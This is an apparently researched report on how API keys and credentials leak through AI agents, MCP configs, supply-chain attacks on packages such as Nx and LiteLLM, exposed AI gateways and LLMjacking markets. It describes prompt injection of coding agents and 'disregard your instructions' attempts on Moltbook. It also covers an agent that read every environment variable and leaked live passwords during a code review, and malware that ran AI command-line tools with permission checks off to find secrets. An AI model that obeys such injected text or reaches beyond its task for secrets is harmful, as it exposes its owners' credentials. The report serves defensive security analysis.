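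Researchers showed that the Comment and Control attack works on widely used products, but their demonstration doesn't measure how often criminals use it. Ganesan attributes the attack to keeping secrets in the environment of an agent that can take a stranger's text as instructions. In related attacks that Ganesan reviews, researchers stole tokens through specially written branch names (a branch is a separate line of work in a repository), and a repository's settings files bypassed the agent's trust warnings. Those safeguards ran inside the agent, where content from the repository could switch them off.

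### Agents that publish keys themselves

AI agents can leak credentials even when no one is attacking them. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the environment variables on the computer, which it already had permission to do, and leaked live passwords.

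Agents can also leak credentials by posting them in public. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post and comment, while people can take part only through an agent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of the site's content, which included 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents. They found that 101 agents had posted a total of 572 strings that matched the pattern of an API key, at least one of which had the format of an Anthropic key.

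The count of 572 may overstate how often agents leak keys. Zhang and colleagues matched patterns without testing whether any key worked, so the matches may include made-up examples and expired keys. Many may also be repeats, since about half of all comments on the site were exact copies of others. Even counting every match, only 0.4% of the agents posted anything that looked like a key. The scan also can't distinguish an agent that leaked a key by accident from one whose owner told it to post the string.

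The same scan found 5,105 apparent attempts by 1,605 accounts to manipulate other agents on the site, for example by telling them to disregard their instructions. These attempts might lead an agent to reveal a key, but Zhang and colleagues don't connect any of them to a particular leaked key.

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant once named Moltbot. Users had made OpenClaw workspaces, the folders where an assistant keeps its files, public on GitHub, and GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in them. One was a token for the note-taking service Notion that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. Another gave full control of a financial start-up's servers.

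### MCP configuration files

Outside tools often need credentials before an agent can use them, and people commonly store those credentials in the tools' configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them, though it can't test every type of key.

Compared with the 28.65 million secrets GitGuardian found on GitHub that year, 24,008 is less than 0.1%. But MCP had existed only since November 2024, and the working keys opened things of value. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists the most common types:

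| Type of working credential | Share |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 19.2% |
| Login details for a PostgreSQL database | 14% |
| Firecrawl key (collects web pages) | 11.9% |
| Perplexity key (AI search) | 11.2% |
| Brave Search key | 11% |

GitGuardian partly blames the official setup guides. To connect an agent to a tool, a developer usually copies an example from the tool's guide and fills in their own details. The guides for several popular MCP servers show the API key inside the configuration file, and examples for PostgreSQL show the database's address, username and password together on one line. A developer who follows the guide and then commits the project folder publishes the key.

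Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025) described the same practice. The security firm found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, PostgreSQL and GitLab took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which often get their values from the agent application's configuration file. One reason is that some services people want to connect to an agent don't support OAuth.

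The figures that Ganesan cites on MCP servers (88% need credentials, 53% rely on static keys and 8.5% use OAuth) come from a survey by the security company Astrix, described in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that seemed to contain MCP servers, favouring popular ones. It had a language model read each project's README (the introductory page that explains what the software does), but did not examine or run the code.

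About 30% of the repositories didn't hold a real server, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers. For 26.4% of servers, the README mentioned credentials but the language model couldn't identify their type. Adding that group to the 53% and the 8.5% gives 88%, so the headline figure includes it. Skverer concedes that the model probably misjudged some of these servers.

The comparison between static keys and OAuth is more reliable. Among the servers whose credential type the model could identify, about 86% used static keys and 14% used OAuth. Projects may have moved towards OAuth since Astrix published the survey in October 2025. Astrix sells credential management for agents and released a free tool for the problem with the results.

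### Saved approvals, transcripts and instruction files

Agents also create files that their users may not think of as holding secrets. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs certain commands. If the user chooses not to be asked again, it saves the approved command in a settings file inside the project. Any password or key in the command is saved too, and a user who commits the whole folder publishes it.

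The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed through this feature in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that 1,122 secrets were in the local settings file and another 1,160 were in repositories' histories, a settings file that teams share, and saved transcripts of conversations with agents. These two figures total 2,282, and neither outlet explains the difference from 2,539. A transcript can preserve whatever was in the model's context, including a key that a script printed, so a key exposed in a conversation can end up on GitHub.

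People also put keys in instruction files. Many projects now include a file that tells coding agents how to work on them, for example which commands run the tests. Radware's *The New .env* searched such files on GitHub and found keys for OpenAI and Stripe, database passwords and, most often, Google keys of the kind that can give access to Gemini. Files written for Gemini leaked most.

In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through an agent's instruction file, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. The developers had apparently written the key down for the agent, which needs one to test a program that uses it, rather than pasting in a setup guide that already contained it. They then published the instruction file along with the code.

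## How many keys are stolen at once?

Most leaks described so far, including the METR theft, exposed one key or a few at a time. Malware on a developer's machine has the same ambient authority as an agent running there, so it can collect nearly every key at once. A break-in at an AI gateway can expose a whole organisation's keys.

The largest thefts of this kind were supply-chain attacks. The attackers added malicious code to software that many people install, and the victims ran it themselves, so the attackers didn't have to break into each machine separately.

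### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building software projects, and developers download its npm packages millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several of these packages. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) traces the break-in to an automated job on GitHub that could run text from the title of a proposed change as if it were code. This let outsiders run commands with permission to edit the Nx repository. The Nx team had already removed the job from the main branch, but it still worked in older branches.

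The malicious versions ran a script when installed. On Mac and Linux machines, it searched for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, ".env" files and cryptocurrency wallets. It then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded what it found in an encoding that anyone can reverse. GitHub disabled these repositories after about eight hours, which was long enough for the attackers and other people to download them.

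GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different credentials in the uploaded files, and about half still worked. The credentials were in 1,079 repositories. Ganesan and others report this number as machines, but a machine that ran the malware twice may have produced two repositories. The average is only about two credentials per repository, but many were GitHub tokens, which gave access to much more.

On 28 August an attacker began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make the victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, while Wiz counted just over 5,500, belonging to more than 400 users and organisations. The newly public code contained 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 worked, roughly ten times as many as in the first theft. The share that worked was lower, at 13%, probably because repositories preserve old keys, while a developer's machine holds the ones in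 current use.

The attackers also used AI tools that the victims had already installed. If the malware found the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, it started the tool with its permission checks turned off and asked it to list files likely to hold secrets. GitGuardian found that the malware tried this on 366 systems and got the list on 95 of them. Some of the tools refused to help collect credentials, but a tool could also fail to produce a list because its login had expired. Wiz reports hundreds of successes, and neither company explains the difference. The malware's own script took tokens and keys without the AI tools, so the refusals may have protected few of the victims' credentials.

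### The Shai-Hulud worm

A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself. The Shai-Hulud worm, active in 2025 and 2026, spread using the credentials it stole. Ganesan describes how it took npm and GitHub tokens from a developer and then published infected versions of the packages the developer maintained. People who installed them could lose their own tokens, and the worm could then infect their packages too.

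Ganesan attributes the spread to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Tying each token to one machine would not be enough, because the worm runs on the developer's machine and could use the token there. Ganesan's proposed replacement therefore also requires a person to approve each release.

In May 2026 an attack named "Mini Shai-Hulud" produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, according to a notice from LiteLLM, the developer of a widely used AI gateway. One of the packages came from the model developer Mistral AI. The number of packages doesn't measure how many people installed them or how many credentials they lost.

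### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM's gateway, itself called LiteLLM, also comes as a Python library. Other AI software often installs the library automatically, so people can have it without knowing.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used to check its code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how attackers replaced a Trivy component with a malicious version on 19 March. Five days later, LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without specifying a version. The malicious component stole LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

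The attackers published two malicious LiteLLM versions on 24 March, the first at 10:39 UTC. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In that time the malware could collect cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables from any machine that installed either version. The attackers had probably also taken over the maintainer's GitHub account. FutureSearch, which first alerted PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the account closed the public bug report while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

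Organisations that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specifies exact versions of its components. People were at risk if they installed or upgraded the Python package that day without choosing a version, or installed other software that did so.

The Hacker News' *Kubernetes Security* puts the number of organisations that may have been exposed at over 2,100 in a headline and more than 2,500 in the text. The estimate comes from the threat intelligence firm CloudSEK, which obtained about 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured. It matched the files to organisations and labelled each match high or medium confidence.

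The files are direct evidence of theft if CloudSEK is right about where they came from, but outsiders can't check this because CloudSEK obtained them from confidential sources. The number of organisations is less certain, because CloudSEK used its own judgement to match files to organisations, and a file that names a company might have come from a contractor's laptop. The Hacker News warns that the totals are "not a victim count". They are best read as a count of organisations that should check their credentials.

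### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

Attackers published another malicious LiteLLM version on 21 October 2026. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a single leaked key:

1. On 27 May someone accidentally committed the master key for one of LiteLLM's agent platforms to a public repository. Staff soon removed the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
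2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that its agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no added limits on its scope.
3. The attacker used the owner's token to run automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. On LiteLLM's internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.
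4. On 21 October the attacker redirected the release process to malicious code, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule a few days earlier. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

LiteLLM's own release process built and signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have exposed it. It stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. This time the attackers also replaced the public container images, which remained available for nearly an hour longer. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database, as well as credentials from the rest of the machine.

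### Why a gateway is a valuable target

According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Azure and Google Gemini at the same time. It may also have permissions in the owner's cloud account and connections to internal services through MCP.

Credentials also pass through the gateway, since each user's program sends one with every request. In March 2026, LiteLLM fixed a bug that copied these credentials into logs in readable form when a customer's own safety filter returned the whole request to the gateway. Administrators, and anyone with access to the monitoring system, could then read them.

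Attackers have broken into real gateways. Microsoft (2026) reports investigating activity against a customer's LiteLLM gateway and two other kinds of AI server. The security company Darktrace found another LiteLLM gateway hijacked to mine cryptocurrency in June 2026. That gateway had access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the server accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet, but Darktrace couldn't prove that the intruder got in that way.

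A day later, another of the customer's accounts was used in a failed attempt to list and run Bedrock models. Darktrace found no evidence connecting the two events. The known harm was therefore limited to stolen computing time, although the intruder could have gained much more through the gateway.

### Wiz's decoy servers

Wiz spent 90 days recording attacks on decoy servers (honeypots) that ran LiteLLM and other AI software. A decoy has no real users, so nearly all the activity on it comes from people or programs looking for a way in.

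Some of the attackers knew LiteLLM well. They read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, because it was not stored on disk. They also asked the gateway which model it was using. Wiz suggests that the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key, run models at the owner's expense or move on.

Other attackers tested whether an agent would run their commands by instructing it to contact a server they controlled. A connection to that server confirmed that it would, even if the attackers never saw the agent's reply. Wiz did not capture the wording of these instructions and reconstructed it from the agents' behaviour. Several attacks on the decoys ended with the installation of cryptocurrency mining software.

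These results show which methods attackers use and which ones work against the software and settings Wiz chose for its decoys. They don't measure how many real servers have the same weaknesses, how many of those servers attackers have broken into, or what the owners lost. Wiz also doesn't report how many attackers it saw or how often each method appeared, so we can't tell which attacks were common even on the decoys.

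### Default keys and checks that fail open

Two of the weaknesses that attackers used on Wiz's decoys are especially damaging on a gateway. The first is a default master key, which is the same on every installation until the owner changes it. An attacker can try this key on every gateway they find, without waiting for one to leak.

The second is a check that fails open, meaning it lets a caller in when it can't confirm who they are. When a token failed the check in LiteLLM's MCP gateway, the server treated its sender as a user with no restrictions instead of returning an error, so any made-up token worked. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that the flaw affects versions before 1.84.0.

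On most servers, either weakness would expose that server's own data. A gateway also forwards requests to other services, using its own valid credentials. Suppose a stranger gets past the gateway's check and asks for a summary of a document. The gateway adds the firm's OpenAI key and forwards the request, so OpenAI receives a valid key from the firm's usual address. Neither OpenAI's key check nor a list of approved addresses can catch the stranger, because only the gateway checks the original caller.

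Replacing the provider's key doesn't help while the weakness remains, because the owner would put the new key into the same gateway, which would keep using it for strangers' requests.

### AI agents that search for gateways

In November 2026 Amazon reported that attackers were using AI agents to find these servers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes how the attackers ran ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates security testing with AI. They aimed it at LiteLLM and at Dify, a program for building AI applications, to steal the keys these programs use for model providers and other services. Amazon recorded the activity on MadPot, its network of decoy servers.

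Amazon's evidence, like Wiz's, concerns what the attackers tried to do. It establishes that someone sent agents to look for these keys, but it can't show how many real keys the agents obtained, because an attack on a decoy has no victim. A decoy also records only what arrives over the network, so investigators may have to infer from behaviour that an AI was in control. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, reports a later MadPot case in which Amazon identified a "probable" AI intruder. The intruder made no typing errors and handled unfamiliar tools in fractions of a second.

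*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes successful real-world intrusions with ARTEX and similar tools. In one, the attacker's leaked logs let Wiz see the intrusion from both the attacker's and the victim's side. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that attackers used AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX, to search for credentials in companies' AWS accounts. These cases confirm that the tools work outside decoys, but nobody knows what share of attacks with them succeed.

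Attackers' own records can show how many keys they have stolen, but the figures may be wrong. In July 2026, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin found the control panel of NadMesh, a network of hijacked machines that searches the internet for exposed AI servers. The Hacker News reports that the panel listed 3,811 different AWS keys. It also showed 17,700 successful malware installations in total and 95,700 in the previous 24 hours, which can't both be true.

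## How quickly are leaked keys used?

Researchers leak keys on purpose to measure how soon strangers use them. On GitHub, the first use has usually come within ten minutes. On other sites, it has come anywhere from under a minute to several days after the leak, and some keys were not used at all.

### How a honeytoken experiment works

A honeytoken, or canary credential, is a credential that looks like it works and raises an alarm when someone uses it. Companies plant them in their own systems to catch intruders. In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) describe how to do this with large numbers of AWS keys and what they learned by leaking some of them on the internet.

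Researchers can measure how quickly leaked keys are used by planting a decoy. They create a key with limited permissions for an AWS account that holds nothing of value. They then leave it where a careless developer might, such as a public GitHub repository, and note the time. Whenever someone tries the key, AWS records the time, their network address and the action they requested. The time to first use is the interval between planting the key and the first of these records.

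Some researchers give the key a few real permissions so they can watch what a thief does next. Others use Canarytokens, a free service that supplies harmless AWS keys and emails the researcher when someone tries one.

### Discovery, checks and harm

Reports of these experiments often merge three different events:

- Discovery happens when a person or program reads the key. Reading a public file leaves no trace at AWS, so a honeytoken can't record it. Researchers can see it only if they run the server that holds the key.
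- A validity check happens when someone asks AWS whether the key works. The usual request, named GetCallerIdentity, returns the account that the key belongs to and changes nothing.
- Harmful use happens when someone uses the key to steal data, spend the owner's money or gain further access.

A leaked key may be found days before anyone first tries it. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) left a key in the source code of a shop's website, and someone first tried it three days later. Pack notes that a crawler, a program that visits web pages one after another, may have collected the key much earlier.

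In 2024 the security company Permiso leaked a key on GitHub, and within minutes someone was using it to run a sexual chatbot service, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The service made more than 75,000 successful model requests in two days, which accounted for most of Permiso's $3,500 bill.

Many thieves inspect an account before they run up charges. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment by the security company Entro in which one visitor first checked how much the account was spending, and another listed the AI models it could use. Visitors tried to run models only after these checks. None of them sent GetCallerIdentity, so an owner who watched only for that request would have missed them all.

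### The experiments side by side

The earliest figures come from Bourke and Grzelak, who published keys on GitHub and on Pastebin, a site for sharing text. *Profiling the abuse of exposed secrets in public repositories* (Mouw, 2020) reports that strangers found 82% of the GitHub keys, after about 30 minutes, but only 9% of the Pastebin keys, after about 25 hours on average. In 2020 the technology-review site Comparitech saw the first abuse of a key on GitHub after one minute (*AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed one group of thieves on GitHub in 2023 (*CloudKeys in the Air*).

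Two experiments compared how quickly leaked keys were used across many sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes how Clutch Security leaked keys in more than a dozen places. The consultancy Cybenari left one key in each of a similar range of places. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest times from Cybenari's experiment.

Three more experiments date from 2026: *Who's watching private repos turn public?* by the start-up Codatus, *Compromised in 90 seconds* by CyberDesserts, and *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* by the security researcher Bob Rudis, who writes as hrbrmstr. CyberDesserts and Rudis measured time from when a visitor took the key, while the other experimenters measured it from when they published the key.

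| Experiment | Place of leak | Keys | First use | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparitech, 2020 | GitHub | Not given | 1 minute | Reconnaissance, then attempts to start servers |
| Mouw, 2020 (second test) | GitHub | 10 | 2 min 56 s | Checks and reconnaissance |
| Unit 42, 2023 | GitHub | Not given | Under 5 minutes | Reconnaissance, then cryptocurrency mining |
| Pack, 2024 | GitHub | 1 | Minutes | Checks |
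| Pack, 2024 | Shop's web page | 1 | 3 days | One check |
| Krebs on Security on Permiso, 2024 | GitHub | 1 | Minutes | 75,000 model requests |
| Help Net Security on Clutch, 2024 | GitHub, Docker Hub | Not given | Minutes | Reconnaissance and attempts to gain more access (all sites) |
| | PyPI, Pastebin, Postman | Not given | Hours | |
| | GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow and others | Not given | 1 to 5 days | |
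| | npm | Not given | Never | |
| ThreatDown on Cybenari | npm | 1 | Under 1 minute | Mixed, including attempts to run AI models (all sites) |
| | PyPI | 1 | 119 s | |
| | GitHub | 1 | 127 s | |
| | Pastebin | 1 | 50 minutes | |
| | Web server | 1 | 47 hours | |
| | Docker Hub | 1 | 6.9 days | |
| Cabra on Entro | GitHub, Pastebin, Reddit | Not given | 9 minutes (average 17) | Reconnaissance, then attempts to run models |
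| Codatus, 2026 | GitHub | 75 | 6 minutes | Mostly checks |
| CyberDesserts, 2026 | Decoy AI server | 6 | About 30 to 105 s after theft, with one at 37 minutes | Checks and reconnaissance |
| hrbrmstr, 2026 | Decoy servers | 52 sets | 10 s after theft | Attempts to run a model |

The GitHub results agree fairly well, considering how much the experiments' designs differ. But most are the fastest times recorded in their experiments, and a typical key may go unused for longer. Across the five repositories in Mouw's second test, the fastest use ranged from about three minutes to nearly 15 hours.

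Comparitech also showed how quickly a thief can use a leaked key to run up a bill. When it leaked a second key with more permissions, more than 1,000 requests to start servers arrived within a minute, all for the largest machines on offer. AWS suspended the account automatically. Requests across the whole experiment came from 547 network addresses, which Comparitech takes as a sign of attackers hiding behind proxies. Most of the abuse came in the first hour.

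### Codatus's 75 repositories

Codatus wanted to know who notices when a private repository becomes public. It put a working AWS key in each of 75 repositories and made each one public for one of five lengths of time between 60 seconds and 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each length.

The earliest use of a leaked key came after 6 minutes, and most first uses came at around 8 minutes. No outsider used a key from the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds. Making the other repositories private again didn't end the risk, since 38 of the 139 recorded uses came afterwards.

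The 139 uses came from three sources:

| Source | Uses | Repositories | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation on two rented servers | 126 | 32 | Only checked that keys worked, repeatedly, for a day |
| One server running the scanner TruffleHog | 8 | 8 | Checked each key once |
| One server running a Python program | 5 | 2 | Listed the account's servers and databases |

Even if none of these repositories overlap, strangers used the keys from at most 42 of the 75. One operation made 91% of the uses. If it had been offline that week, Codatus would have recorded 13 uses from no more than 10 repositories, and might have concluded that few people were watching for leaked keys.

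Codatus recorded no harmful use. The Python program went furthest, but it only listed the account's contents. The six minutes are therefore the time it took someone to notice and test a key. The visitor who checked 32 repositories may have been collecting keys to use or sell later, but the records can't confirm this.

### Ten seconds from theft to first use

The 2026 decoy servers let researchers measure the time between a key's discovery and its use. hrbrmstr's servers offered files that appeared to contain cloud credentials. Each time a visitor requested one, the server supplied new AWS credentials, so later use could be traced to that request.

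On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later, it used them to send requests to Amazon's Bedrock service. It requested Nova Micro, the cheapest of Amazon's own models, 19 times, and AWS refused every request because the credentials had no permissions. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels tried the same model, also ten seconds after taking a credential. The decoys' logs have no record of the Brussels machine, so the Brussels timing is based on the credential's recorded creation time.

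The visitors disguised their requests as traffic from well-known AI companies' web crawlers. hrbrmstr counted six addresses over six days but couldn't tell whether they belonged to one person or several, so the ten-second figure may describe only a single program.

CyberDesserts ran a decoy AI server for five days in May 2026. It reports six cases in which someone used a key about 30 to 105 seconds after a theft, and a seventh in which this took 37 minutes. In the clearest case, one machine read a key, checked it 74 seconds later and spent the next six minutes testing whether it gave access to storage, email and notification services.

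The other times are less certain. Strangers used only two of the six keys that CyberDesserts planted, although visitors from 33 addresses requested the most frequently requested file. In several cases the machine that used a key had never visited the decoy, so someone else must have passed the key on. CyberDesserts matched each use to a recent theft, but an earlier visitor could have supplied the key, which would make the true time between theft and use longer.

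Both experiments measure the interval from when a thief reads the file, which may be days after the key is exposed. So they don't show that a key on a web server is safe for only ten seconds after it leaks. CyberDesserts recorded its first case on the second day and reported an interval of less than a minute. Measured from publication, the interval would have been hours at least. Once a key is stolen, its owner has almost no time to react. According to CyberDesserts, AWS usually delivers its activity log 5 to 15 minutes after a request, so the thief has usually finished checking the key before the owner can see the request.

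### How fast AWS restricts a leaked key

GitHub scans public repositories for AWS keys and reports them to AWS, which then applies a quarantine policy. AWS says this policy blocks certain actions but leaves the key working to avoid breaking the customer's own systems. AWS also warns the customer, who has to revoke the key. AWS does not guarantee how quickly it will respond to a reported key.

In Codatus's experiment, AWS applied the restriction 4.5 to 9 hours after each repository became public. Compared with the earliest use, at 6 minutes:

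- 4.5 hours is 270 minutes, and 270 / 6 = 45.
- 9 hours is 540 minutes, and 540 / 6 = 90.

The restriction therefore took 45 to 90 times as long as the fastest stranger took to use a leaked key, and about 34 to 68 times as long as the more typical 8 minutes to first use.

Other researchers saw AWS act much faster. AWS restricted Mouw's keys on GitHub within a minute and Unit 42's within two. Thieves started using Unit 42's keys about four minutes after the restriction, and the researchers had to remove it to see the mining operation. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) records a delay of only 22 seconds on GitLab, with a scanning feature turned on that is off by default.

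Codatus doesn't explain why its keys took hours. The reason may be that it made whole repositories public, while Mouw and Unit 42 added keys to repositories that were already public. GitHub may scan new commits immediately but queue newly public repositories. Codatus states that GitHub reported the keys immediately, which would mean the delay was at AWS, but it gives no times for those reports.

Even a quick restriction can fail to block the abuse. AWS had flagged and restricted Permiso's key, but the policy didn't cover Bedrock then, so the chatbot service kept running. AWS added Bedrock to the policy shortly before Krebs on Security published the story. It said that the researchers had ignored its warning and basic precautions, and that it had later stopped the abuse by restricting the account further. A restricted key also still passes validity checks. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held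 Full Admin Rights*, by Truffle Security, counts 929 AWS users under quarantine whose leaked keys still worked.

### Why the results differ

Thieves find keys fastest where a site announces new material. GitHub publishes a feed of public activity that any program can check every minute or so. GitHub's *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (2018) announced a five-minute delay to this feed, and its *REST API endpoints for events* now gives a range of 30 seconds to 6 hours. A delay of about five minutes, plus time to download and scan the files, would fit Codatus's first uses at 6 to 8 minutes and would explain why nobody used the keys that were public for 60 seconds. Codatus's author, posting as peternovakdev, agreed with a reader that something must be delaying the repositories' appearance.

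The delayed feed can't explain every result. After GitHub had announced the five-minute delay, Comparitech, Mouw and Cybenari all recorded uses of leaked keys within three minutes. Whoever tried the keys may have used GitHub's other activity feeds, which it did not delay, or the delay may have varied in length.

GitLab has no feed as convenient, according to ramimac.me, and nobody tried the key it left there for a week. Mouw and Cybenari also saw no uses on GitLab, but Clutch saw keys used there after a day or more. Keys on ordinary websites must first be found by a crawler, and the first uses came after 47 hours in Cybenari's test and three days in Pack's.

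The way a key appears in a file also affects whether it is used. In Mouw's first test, strangers used only 2 of 10 ordinary AWS keys on GitHub. In the second they used all 10, after Mouw switched to new accounts, wrote the keys in a more recognisable format, added them in separate commits and left them up for longer. Unit 42 first published its keys in Base64, an easily reversed encoding, and nobody used them. The same thieves found plain-text keys within minutes.

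Experienced thieves try to avoid decoys. Unit 42 believes the group it followed kept a list of AWS accounts that leaked keys too often. The researchers had to create new accounts to avoid that list. Permiso found that some sellers of stolen model access check whether the owner is recording prompts, and leave if so. Honeytoken experiments may therefore miss the most careful thieves.

Some attempts to use leaked keys come from security companies and researchers rather than thieves. Almost all the attempts on Pack's GitHub key came from one company, and Pack later told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2024) that both attackers and security companies had used it. Cybenari acknowledges in its report, reproduced in translation in prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, that some uses on npm and PyPI may have come from legitimate services that run every new package. Security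 researchers also send GetCallerIdentity, as Truffle Security did when it retested leaked keys. A single check is therefore weak evidence of a crime, although the 75,000 requests on Permiso's key leave little doubt.

Small samples add to the disagreement. Someone used Cybenari's npm key in under a minute, but nobody ever used Clutch's. On Docker Hub, Clutch saw use within minutes, while Cybenari saw none for almost a week. Each of Cybenari's times comes from a single key, so repeating the test could easily give different results.

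Most of the organisations behind these experiments also sell security products or plan to. Codatus ends its report by offering early access to a $99-a-month service that would warn customers when a repository becomes public. Clutch Security (2024), which sells an alternative to regular key rotation, says it replaced its keys every hour, leaked each replacement and saw the same rate of abuse. This shows that hourly rotation is too slow to stop a thief who arrives within minutes, but not that replacing a leaked key fails, because the owner wouldn't normally leak the new one. Mouw, at the University of Amsterdam, and Pack, a student intern, had no such product to promote and also saw strangers use GitHub keys within minutes.

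All of these experiments timed AWS keys, which are useful for research because AWS records each attempt to use them. None timed a key issued by OpenAI, Anthropic or another model developer. The programs that visited hrbrmstr's decoys looked for such keys by requesting the files where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools keep their settings, but the decoys returned AWS credentials.

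## What do thieves do with access to a model?

Some thieves use the language model themselves and others sell access to it, in both cases at someone else's expense. This is called LLMjacking. Researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024 in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), which described thieves who took cloud credentials from a poorly maintained web server and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude.

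### From a stolen key to a cheap request

Brucato reconstructed the steps from the requests the thieves sent and the script that produced them:

1. **Testing the key.** The script could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock. On Bedrock, it asked Claude for a reply with a maximum length of minus one. AWS rejected the request as invalid, but a credential without access to Claude would have produced a different error. The thief learned that the key could run the model without running it.
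2. **Checking for records.** AWS logs each request to a model but doesn't keep the text of prompts and answers unless the customer turns on a separate setting. The thieves looked up that setting.
3. **Pooling the keys.** A relay is a server that takes a customer's request, forwards it with one of the keys in its pool and returns the answer. Some of the thieves' requests carried the signature of a public relay program, OAI Reverse Proxy. Customers of a relay never see the keys, and the operator can replace one that stops working.
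4. **Selling requests.** Brucato inferred this step from the relay and did not observe a sale.

Thieves have since automated the testing. One program stole credentials from a decoy and tried them ten seconds later. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* describes a later Sysdig report in which thieves used stolen cloud credentials to turn on models the owner had not enabled.

Brucato's report is best known for the figure of $46,000 a day, which is an estimate of the maximum cost and not a bill that anyone received. Providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a credential. AWS let an account process 500,000 tokens of Claude 2 a minute in each region, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand:

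500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

A thief would have to use the entire quota in four regions every minute of the day to reach this sum.

### The market for discounted access

Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that sellers offer access at 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices. They also sell stolen session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website, and "checkers" that test whether the tokens still work. In one collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, Okta, a login security company that employs Kirk, found thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

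Many buyers are in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* explains that developers there send requests through relays called "transfer stations" and often pay about 10% of the official price, using WeChat or Alipay.

A relay that sells cheap access isn't necessarily using stolen keys. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found relays that abused free trials, forwarded requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots or paid with stolen cards. Kirk describes Poison Claude, a relay with nearly 900 active users that ran on $100 promotional credits from AWS. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to a chatbot or coding tool into an API, and 93% of them dated from 2026. None of these investigations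 measured the share of relay traffic that runs on stolen keys.

The buyer may not get the advertised model either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three popular relays, using a method that identifies a model from the way it answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the relays. The identification method can make mistakes, and the study didn't establish where the relays got their access.

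### Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar Security traced one marketplace to the people who test endpoints for it. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoys that imitated badly configured AI servers and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days around the start of 2026.

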